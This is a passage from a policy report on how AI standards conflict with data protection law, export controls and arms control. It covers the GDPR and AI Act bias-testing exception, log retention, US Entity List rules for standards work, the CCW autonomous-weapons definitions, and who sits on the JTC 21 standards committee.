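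Notification protects the member state from the charge of breaching its treaty duties, but it does less for airlines. Another country can still fine an airline that arrives without the records or refuse it landing rights, while European authorities can fine the same airline for handing the records over. Only an agreement that satisfies both sides solves that problem, and the EU and Canada did not sign a new one until 2024.

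Meanwhile the Court tightened the rules inside the EU. Its 2022 judgment on false alarms in passenger screening, case C-817/19, came after Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the EU directive into effect. Reading the directive strictly, the Court further ruled that states may not keep every passenger's data beyond six months, although the directive allows five years. States may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise select particular routes. The Court also barred self-learning AI that can change the screening criteria without human review.

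The shorter period does not breach ICAO's rules, because five years is a recommended maximum. But the judgment widened the gap between what EU states may do with the data and what ICAO's standards allow other countries to do. Because of the ban on self-learning systems, a technical standard that let a screening model update itself between reviews would be of no use to a European passenger data unit, however good the model's test results were.

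### Why an ISO privacy certificate is not a GDPR certificate

AI standards do not yet bind anyone as tightly as ICANN's contracts or ICAO's annexes do, so their problems with data protection law are mostly wide conflicts or gaps. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, traces the friction between the AI Act and the GDPR to their different starting points. The AI Act is a product safety law that takes account of individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right.

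Confusion over privacy certificates is older than the AI Act. In 2019 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27701, which describes how an organisation should manage personal data. An annex to that edition matches the standard's clauses with articles of the GDPR, much as Annex Z does in a harmonised standard. Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27701. Customers could easily take it for proof of compliance with the GDPR, but it has no such status.

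One reason is that the GDPR limits who may issue the official certification it provides for in Article 42. Under Article 43, the data protection authority or the national accreditation body must first approve the certifier. An accreditation body must do so under ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, together with extra requirements from the data protection authority. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 27701 work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is for bodies that certify management systems.

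The two kinds of certifier examine different things. Suppose the company with the hiring software stores video interviews for three years. An ISO/IEC 27701 auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for privacy, assessed the risks, set a retention period and reviewed it. A GDPR certifier must check whether keeping the videos that long is lawful. The company could therefore pass the ISO audit by carefully documenting a retention period that the GDPR certifier would find unlawful.

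The other reason is the standard's content. An authority must approve the criteria for each GDPR certificate, and the EDPB must approve them if the certificate is to count as a European Data Protection Seal across the EU. The EDPB approved the first such seal, Europrivacy, in 2022 and announced another in July 2024. Nobody has approved ISO/IEC 27701 as a set of criteria. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, whose experts helped to write the standard, has said that it is not a GDPR certification. Companies can use the 2025 edition without first adopting ISO's information security standard, but it is still a standard for management systems.

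Supporters of ISO/IEC 27701 can fairly reply that auditing an organisation's data handling every year may reveal more than checking a single process. The standard can also help a company produce the records that the GDPR requires. Even official certification under Article 42 of the GDPR leaves the company fully responsible for compliance and creates no presumption of conformity like the one in the AI Act, though an authority may take it into account when setting a fine.

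As with ISO/IEC 42001, no law attaches a presumption to the certificate, so its mismatch with the GDPR is only a gap.

### Testing for bias without breaking Article 9

To test whether its hiring tool disadvantages women, a provider needs to know each applicant's sex, which it can usually record under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Testing whether the tool disadvantages Black or disabled applicants requires data on ethnic origin or health, and Article 9 bans the use of such data unless an exception applies. The ban also covers religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

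Some testers infer ethnic origin from surnames or postcodes, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. Testers can ask for explicit consent, but applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, in which case their consent is not free. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would distort the test.

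Statistics make the tension worse. Take a tool that selects 30% of applicants from the majority and 25% from an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of applicants. With 1,000 applicants, only 50 belong to the minority, and the standard error of the gap is about 6.6 percentage points:

√(0.2975 × 0.7025 × (1/50 + 1/950)) ≈ 0.066

The real gap of five points is smaller than the error, so the test cannot distinguish it from chance. To bring the error down to two points, as in the comparison of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the provider needs about 11,000 applicants, of whom 550 belong to the minority. It must also know the ethnic origin of all 11,000 to tell the two groups apart. This conflicts with data protection law, under which the provider should use as little sensitive data as possible.

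The original AI Act dealt with this in Article 10(5). It allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data, the GDPR's term for sensitive data, where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The legal hook was an exception in Article 9 for laws that serve a substantial public interest. The Act added six conditions, which still apply:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
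- The provider limits the reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or can see the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

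Employers and other users of AI ("deployers" in the Act) could not rely on this exception, nor could providers of systems outside the high-risk list. This was a problem because employers often have applicants' data that the software company lacks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the exception to all providers and deployers and to lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

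The authorities supported part of this. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that bias left in a system may harm more people than testing for it does. But they wanted the strict necessity requirement restored. They also asked legislators to limit the exception for systems outside the high-risk list to serious cases and to give examples.

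The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. It extends the exception as the Commission wanted but keeps the strict necessity requirement that the authorities wanted. The newly included users may rely on the exception only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The law's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and shuts out certain groups. The new users may test for bias but are not required to.

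| | Article 10(5), original Act | Article 4a, since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Also deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models |
| Threshold | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six |
| Place in the Act | High-risk requirements | General provisions |

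Moving the exception also let legislators make it available from August 2026. The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for hiring tools to December 2027. If the exception had stayed among them, providers would have had to wait until then for permission to run the tests that prepare them for the deadline.

Article 4a settles the conflict between the two laws, but a standard can create a new one. prEN 18283, JTC 21's draft on bias, is still in development, and three of the six conditions will limit what it can require. If it required every provider to measure results by ethnic origin, it would make routine a kind of processing that the Act allows only exceptionally, after the provider has shown that other data would not be enough. If it required an outside laboratory to repeat the test on the original records, the provider would probably breach the ban on access by others. If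 it required providers to keep those records so that someone could reproduce the result later, it would contradict the duty to delete them. This last conflict is a real risk because the Commission wants reproducible tests in harmonised standards. The standard could avoid it by having providers keep the test code, the summary figures and perhaps a synthetic dataset instead.

The provider would be responsible for a mistake here, because its presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the amended Act says that, apart from Article 4a and one other provision, the Act does not affect the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities have the primary role in supervising processing under Article 4a.

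### Logs and storage limits

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a hiring tool, a log entry might show the time, the model version, the applicant's number, the score and whether a recruiter overruled the score. That is personal data about the applicant, and some of it concerns the recruiter.

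The GDPR prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but sets no fixed time limit. The AI Act avoids an open contradiction with this rule because Article 26, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, in particular EU data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 contains the same exception.

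It is unclear what counts as providing otherwise. The better reading is probably that only a specific rule, such as a national law with a fixed deadline or an order from an authority, overrides the six-month minimum. The general principle of storage limitation would then apply only after the six months. If the principle alone were enough to override the minimum, the minimum would have little effect, since a deployer could nearly always argue that it no longer needed its logs, even after a month. During the first six months, the company has a legal obligation to keep the log, which is a lawful basis under the GDPR, and the applicant cannot demand its deletion.

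The company needs a reason to keep logs for longer than six months. German employers usually delete rejected applications after about half a year, when the deadlines for discrimination claims have passed, and the same reasoning could justify keeping a hiring tool's logs for about as long. An AI developer might want to keep logs for several years to detect slow changes in a model's behaviour. ICANN faced a similar dispute over a 2013 rule that required registrars to keep certain customer data for two years after a registration ends. European authorities objected, and ICANN eventually granted waivers to individual registrars.

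Two logging standards, JTC 21's prEN 18229-1 and SC 42's ISO/IEC 24970, will influence how these questions arise in practice. Both were still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The most important choice for data protection in both may be what a system records, more than how long anyone keeps the records. An entry containing the applicant's full CV puts the applicant at risk for every month it is stored. If the entry contains only a number, and the key linking numbers to names is stored separately, the company can delete the key early and still study how the model behaved.

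Once the key is gone, a rejected applicant who sues can no longer use the log to prove how the tool scored her. Shorter storage protects people from misuse of their data but can also deprive them of evidence. A standard would do better to require a documented storage period for each purpose and leave its length to the law of the sector, because a single period would be wrong for some systems. The duties do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so there are no rulings to rely on.

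### What the authorities have said about AI standards

In 2025 and 2026 the data protection authorities said more about the lack of AI standards than about their content. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

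In their January opinion, the EDPB and EDPS conceded that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but they were still "sincerely concerned" about fundamental rights. Systems put on the market before the rules apply are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so each month of delay exempts more of them. The authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, that may depend less on standards. They also doubted the Commission's plan to start the rules only once it had decided that standards and other support were ready, because companies could not have known the date in advance. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

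The EDPS has also shown how a data protection authority can use an ISO standard without accepting its priorities. In November 2025 it published 55 pages of guidance on AI risks for the EU's institutions. National Law Review's *EDPS Issues Comprehensive AI Risk Management Guidance for EU Institutions* (2025) reports that the guidance follows the method of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The EDPS keeps the steps of identifying, analysing and treating risks, but applies them to risks to the people whose data a system uses, with fairness as one of five main areas. This partly answers the complaint that international standards protect the wrong party, because the same procedure can protect either organisations or individuals, as long as someone with authority specifies whose harm counts.

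Companies are still waiting for official advice on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In October 2025, the EDPB was writing joint guidelines with the Commission's AI Office (*109th Plenary meeting*). In June 2026, the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, expected a first draft soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026). No draft appears to have come out by early December. JTC 21 is therefore writing its standards on bias, datasets and logging without the guidelines, and any correction may have to wait until the standards are revised.

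The July amendment will not fill this gap either. It orders the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and other EU product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, but the GDPR is not among the laws it lists. So a company may get a single standard for an AI system in a lift, but still have to work out for itself how the logging standard fits with the GDPR's storage limits.

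The EDPS will have to apply both the AI Act and data protection law to the EU's own institutions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how it is preparing to act as their market surveillance authority under the AI Act and as a notified body, an official assessor of high-risk systems. It plans to keep these jobs strictly separate from its data protection work. If an EU agency buys a system that follows a cited standard, the EDPS's AI Act staff must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, but its data protection staff can still find that the system uses personal data unlawfully.

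## Conflicts with export controls and arms control

Data protection law limits what a finished standard can require of a company. Export controls can apply earlier, in the meetings where engineers write the standard, because explaining a technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it. Arms control raises a separate problem because civilian standards define words such as "autonomy" while governments still disagree about what those words should mean for weapons.

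### How a conversation becomes an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. An engineer exports technology when she emails a design abroad or describes it to a foreign visitor in the United States. The Commerce Department, which administers the regulations, keeps an Entity List of companies and people who may not receive anything the regulations cover unless the supplier has a licence. IEEE (2019) warned its members that an email or a conversation can count as a transfer to someone on the list, and that violations can lead to large fines or prison.

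The regulations do not cover information that is already public, so an engineer may speak freely at a conference that anyone can attend, even if employees of a listed company are in the audience. Standards committees are harder to classify because they admit people from many companies and countries but usually keep their drafts and discussions private until publication. Suppose an American engineer has to explain unpublished details of her employer's method for testing AI chips to persuade a committee to adopt it. If someone from a listed company sits on the committee, she may need a licence to share those details.

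Standards bodies promise that everyone with an interest can take part, and openness is also one of the WTO's principles for international standards. The engineer can respect both that promise and the law by keeping quiet, so this is not a conflict in the narrow sense, but a standard is likely to be worse when the people writing it keep quiet.

### Huawei and the IEEE

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on the Entity List with 68 of its affiliates. Suppliers now needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse. Huawei was one of the most active contributors to mobile phone standards, so American engineers often met its staff in committees.

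The IEEE is a New York corporation, so it has to follow US law even in its activities abroad. Six days after the listing, it told members that Huawei and its staff could still attend and speak at public conferences. They could not join private meetings that involved technical discussion, review or edit papers that the IEEE had not yet accepted for publication, or order items as minor as an IEEE coffee mug from the United States.

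Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended its dealings with the IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the IEEE asked the US government for clarification and learned that export controls did not apply to its publishing. On 2 June the IEEE replaced its guidance with a statement that let employees of listed companies review and edit papers again and dropped the ban on private technical discussions in planning meetings (IEEE, 2019).

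The restriction lasted eleven days and mostly affected journals, since the IEEE had issued separate guidance for standards work. The law did not change during that time. The IEEE had read it more strictly than the government did because a mistake could have exposed its volunteers to prosecution. Companies in standards committees had the same reason to be cautious.

### The exemption for standards work

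The department tried several times to ease that caution. The preamble to the latest rule, published in the US government's official gazette, the Federal Register (2024), describes these attempts in order.

| Measure | What participants could share without a licence | With whom | Harm it was meant to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | What was necessary for developing 5G standards | Huawei | Sudden disruption to telecommunications |
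| Rule of June 2020 | Low-level technology and software | Huawei and its listed affiliates | The gap that the expiring temporary licence would leave |
| Rule of September 2022 | The same, plus specified technology and software for encryption | Companies listed under the main provision of the Entity List | American silence in committees with other listed companies |
| Rule of July 2024 | The same items as in 2022 | Anyone | Doubt about the remaining listed companies and about work on standards already published |

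"Low-level" here means items that are on no control list or that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The 2020 rule failed because it covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Hundreds of other companies were on the Entity List, and committee members often do not know each other's employers. American companies stopped sharing data in some international bodies, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

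The 2022 rule covered more companies, but only those listed under one provision. The department had added more than 400 under other provisions since June 2020, and companies had to check which provision applied to each. One organisation said its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. The rule also covered only standards "with which compliance is not mandatory". Five commenters objected that engineers do the same work whether or not a standard is mandatory, and that national laws later make some voluntary standards compulsory.

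In July 2024 the department stopped trying to define who could receive the information. Instead, it excluded standards work from the export regulations if the information is of the permitted kind and the work concerns a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. The department also deleted the wording about compliance not being mandatory. It issued the text as an "interim final rule", which took effect at once while the department collected further comments.

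The department concluded that losing American influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see low-level technology, which reversed the usual logic of export controls. Its evidence came largely from companies and standards organisations, which had an interest in lighter rules, and it had received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version. Still, the harm they described is plausible, since a company gains little from any single contribution and risks prosecution if it misjudges one.

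The exemption does not cover technology for designing the most advanced AI chips, which needs a licence even when the aim is a public standard. It also does not affect the Treasury's financial sanctions or the State Department's controls on weapons technology, which are separate systems that the Commerce Department cannot waive. Most of SC 42's subjects, such as terminology and risk management, do not involve such sensitive technology, so the exemption probably removes nearly all of the conflict for its American members.

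### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country.

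The draft distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to a service, so a foreign customer could still use a Chinese model over the internet. Companies already have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), although the list is not final. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt.

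For standards work, the Chinese exemption is narrower than the American one because, as reported, it covers only information that is already public, whereas the American rule covers unpublished information if the resulting standard will be published. A Chinese engineer who wants to offer SC 42 an unpublished method on the list might therefore need a licence, unless her employer publishes the method first. Employers may not want to do that, since publication makes the method available to competitors even if the committee rejects it.

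It is also uncertain whether contributing to a committee counts as an export. Chinese law defines technology exports as transfers abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An engineer who gives a committee a method for free is not trading, but her contribution may count as cooperation. The same doubt applies to ISO standards themselves, which anyone can buy but nobody may freely copy. An American commenter raised this problem in 2022, arguing that the definition of "published" in US law did not fit copyrighted standards. The department solved it by exempting standards work separately, and China could do the same in its final text.

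If both countries controlled unpublished AI technology without exempting standards work, their engineers might be able to share little beyond published information at standards meetings. This is still a prediction, since the Chinese list is a draft. Technology control lists are also unlikely to cover most AI standards, which describe how organisations should manage their systems.

### Two meanings of autonomy

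Standards writers and arms negotiators both need to define when a machine acts on its own. ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI terms, reserves "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The glossary entry *autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes this definition. A system that cannot do this is automated, however little help it needs. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) sets out the standard's levels of automation, which place autonomy above "full automation", in which a system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention.

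Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed that such a weapon is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, analyses this wording, which does not require the weapon to choose its own goals.

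The two definitions can classify the same machine differently:

| Machine | ISO/IEC 22989 | CCW text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and strikes any radar station in an area its crew has marked out | Automated | Autonomous weapon |
| A missile that homes in on one tank its crew has picked | Automated | Probably not an autonomous weapon |
| Warehouse software that can change its own goals | Autonomous | Not a weapon |

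The first two rows differ in who picks the target. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, the group's chair explained that attackers choosing a particular formation is different from a machine deciding what to strike within a category. He also said that the text's criterion is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers designed it for.

The gap between the two vocabularies widens when negotiators propose limits. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the September text has since replaced, would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon that met this condition would not be autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the draft. The condition seems to have survived in some form, because Türkiye declared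 in September that the agreed text still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised.

Neither definition is mistaken. Engineers want to compare many kinds of system, and a definition that few systems meet keeps "autonomous" from becoming an advertising term. Negotiators want to cover weapons that exist now, which can kill the wrong person without being able to rewrite their own goals. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that engineers understand autonomy differently from lawyers and philosophers, and recommends that a definition state the level of autonomy it refers to. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition or standard for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon. The most cited definition, from the US Defense Department, is close to the CCW text.

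### Who has to be in control

The same difficulty arises with oversight. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a system as controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene, which allows a second machine to do the supervising. That makes sense in a power station, where an automatic cut-off reacts faster than an operator can. But accepting this definition in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons would concede the main point in dispute, which is whether a human must be in control.

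The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and be able to switch the weapon off in time. In August 2026, the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep these detailed measures. The ICRC also considered it essential that weapons identify and select targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. It wanted two further rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

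A South Korean broadcaster, citing anonymous sources, reported that American and Russian diplomats had the requirement of predictable and reliable operation deleted during the last 15 hours of the September talks (Yu, 2026, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*). Austria's delegate publicly confirmed part of this account, regretting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript).

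The deletion of "predictability" and "reliability" matters for standards because engineers can test these properties, unlike "judgement". If the text had kept them, states would have needed test methods, and civilian standards would have been an obvious place to find them. Governments disagree about the remaining requirement of control and human judgement. Russia holds that each state should decide what form the control takes. Türkiye declared that the words create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war.

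### After the review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the September text. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Of the 128 members, a group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

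Løvold (2026), whose organisation works for a treaty on AI weapons, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the final night went badly for the treaty's supporters. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

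On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Members will decide only at the end whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. No treaty yet defines an autonomous weapon, and none is likely to before 2028.

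### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act does not fill the gap, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's recitals justify this exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states under the EU's treaties and that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

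Because of the exclusion, the Act sets no requirements for a targeting system, so a company that follows EN 18286 while building one gains no presumption of conformity. The Commission's citation of a standard therefore cannot make a weapon lawful in the EU if an arms treaty prohibits it.

The word "exclusively" makes the exemption hard to apply to systems with both military and civilian uses. Suppose a company sells software that finds people in drone footage to both an army and a police force. The Act covers the police version, and it also covers police use of the army's version. The company will probably maintain one codebase, so the civilian rules on logging and oversight may shape the military product. A system designed for battlefield conditions can also enter police work, and the ICRC objects to anti-personnel weapons partly because of that possibility.

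International standards have no such boundary, so an arms manufacturer can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and a defence ministry can require it in a tender. South Korea's AI law also has a security exception. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, a side event at the Geneva talks in September 2026 compared it with the EU's to explore what negotiators could learn from the two laws about human control.

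### IEEE's defence work

Some standards bodies write directly for the military. In 2024, a research group hosted by the IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, published a framework for human decisions about autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. The framework covers a system's whole life cycle and identifies the technical questions that people must answer to meet legal requirements and establish who is responsible. Its subject is close to the CCW's, but it is a white paper with no requirements that anyone could certify. The group's page at IEEE SA lists no active standards or active projects to write any.

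The IEEE's defence standards deal with procurement. According to IEEE SA, a joint working group with the US Defense Department has a project on technical reviews and audits in defence programmes. A joint committee also developed a related standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7, which adapts general systems engineering methods to defence projects (ISO, 2025). Such standards set out how a ministry can check that a contractor has built what it ordered, but not how much control a soldier should have.

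### Breach or risk?

No AI standard is known to have caused a breach of an arms control treaty. This is unsurprising, because no treaty on autonomous weapons exists and the September text creates no obligations of its own. Older rules, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, do bind states, but a state that broke them with an AI weapon would be responsible for its own decision to use it, whatever standard the manufacturer had followed. There is stronger evidence of a conflict with export controls, because the US government accepted that its rules had driven American companies out of standards work. Even so, no engineer is known to have been punished for what they told a committee.

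In arms control, terms borrowed from civilian standards might mislead officials. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A manufacturer could truthfully describe the radar-hunting drone as "not autonomous" under ISO/IEC 22989, and a hurried reviewer might then skip the questions meant for autonomous weapons. A competent reviewer would look at what the drone does. The risk is a reason to define terms in procurement documents, but only a weak reason to rewrite the standard.

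The final September text covers components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. The chair said that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because any sensor in a military network might supply the data for a strike. If he is right, states might have to review equipment that is not usually thought of as a weapon, possibly including cameras and software built to civilian standards so that they can connect to anything.

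The risk would grow if the expert group produced a binding protocol in 2028 that required human control without specifying a test for it. Governments would need a test, and some might accept conformity with a civilian standard as proof of human control. If that standard let another machine count as the controller, a ministry could approve a weapon that the protocol prohibits.

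## How conflicts are found before a standard takes effect

JTC 21 writes standards for the AI Act, and the checks on its drafts mostly compare them with that law, so a conflict with another law can pass all of them. The Act excludes military systems, and engineers who define "control" for civilian software have no particular reason to ask how a weapons reviewer will read the word. But *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that JTC 21's vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, expects armed forces to rely on civilian AI standards because they lack the skills and resources to write their own.

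### Why committees miss conflicts

A drafting rule explains part of the problem. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the rulebook for writing international standards, forbids committees to put contractual, legal or statutory requirements into a standard. CEN and CENELEC follow largely the same rules. The rule makes sense, because a standard sold in more than 170 countries cannot repeat the law of one of them, and a private certifier should not decide whether a customer has broken the law. But it also lets a committee finish its text without looking up any law. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, organisations must take account of the legal requirements that apply to them, but they have to find out for themselves what those are. A committee that follows the rule can still contradict a statute, for instance by setting a storage period longer than data protection law allows.

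Committees also tend to notice only the conflicts that their members know how to look for. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 objected to ISO's definition of "risk" until JTC 21 had to compare it with the AI Act. The definition covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, so a European standard that used it would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit".

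Committees often start with an open call for contributions, and companies can submit their existing internal AI policies as a starting text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said this lets them frame the discussion. A company's policy probably reflects the legal risks that worry its lawyers, which may not include the risks to a rejected job applicant.

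JTC 21 is better placed than most committees to notice problems with rights. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites members such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. The Commission said that clearly more experts from societal organisations, especially in law and fundamental rights, were taking part than for other product safety laws. It mentioned no comparable group for trade law or export controls.

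### Two counts of who sits on JTC 21

Two organisations have tried to count JTC 21's members by the interests they represent, and their results seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's inclusiveness group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Questionnaire sent out in March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 people whose online profiles or posts linked them to JTC 21 | Experts who answered the questionnaire |
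| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
| What outsiders can check | The method | Only the Commission's summary |

Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the 143 people on its list by searching LinkedIn. It could not confirm every membership, though several insiders told it that the list seemed accurate. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the list covers at most about 70% of them. It probably overrepresents consultants, who win clients by advertising their expertise, though the group saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises a membership online.

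The questionnaire has a similar weakness. The inclusiveness group sent it out, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman the headline result without a response rate. The figures are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

Much of the disagreement may come from how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, and grouped them because consultants need not say publicly who pays them. It also counted 23 people from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. If the remaining 29 of the 143 people are mostly officials and independent experts, 65 people (45%) come from outside industry. That share would pass half if seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, so both counts could describe roughly the same committee.

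Until the questionnaire, the Commission itself accepted that industry had the majority. In January 2025 it defended this as normal for highly technical work. The defence has some merit, because companies know how their systems fail and will have to apply the resulting standard.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A member of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert noticed people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, so nobody can check how typical their experience is. But Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in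 every working group.

National bodies cast the votes, and their industry share is easier to establish because some publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, as did 4% of the French committee's members. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. The EU funds ANEC, Small Business Standards and two organisations representing trade unions and environmental groups to take part in European standards work, but none of the four can vote.

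### Commission officials in the meetings

Legal observers are the earliest check on a draft. The Commission has registered seven officials with JTC 21 as "observers and counsellors". They have no vote, but they explain what the AI Act requires and warn the experts when a draft departs from it.

The Commission used to rely on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, and it told the Ombudsman that standards commonly reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or another round of revision. An official who attends the drafting meetings can save time by pointing out such a fault while the experts are still debating the clause.

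The seven officials are much better placed to spot a conflict with the AI Act than with any other law. All of them work for the Commission's digital department, while other departments handle trade, equality and most data protection law. Five belong to the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The Commission describes the other two as less active, although one comes from a unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy and might be the most likely of the seven to notice a conflict with privacy rules.

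The officials also have limited information about the people they are observing. The membership list on CEN-CENELEC's platform names the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. An email address may show the employer, but it would not show who a consultant's client is.

### The review of February 2025

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its in-house research centre read every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act, 21 months after the Commission had asked for them and two months before the first deadline.

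The reviewers found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission has given no public examples. A hypothetical case would be a draft that requires a provider of hiring software to monitor performance without specifying what to measure, or two drafts that require different records of the same test.

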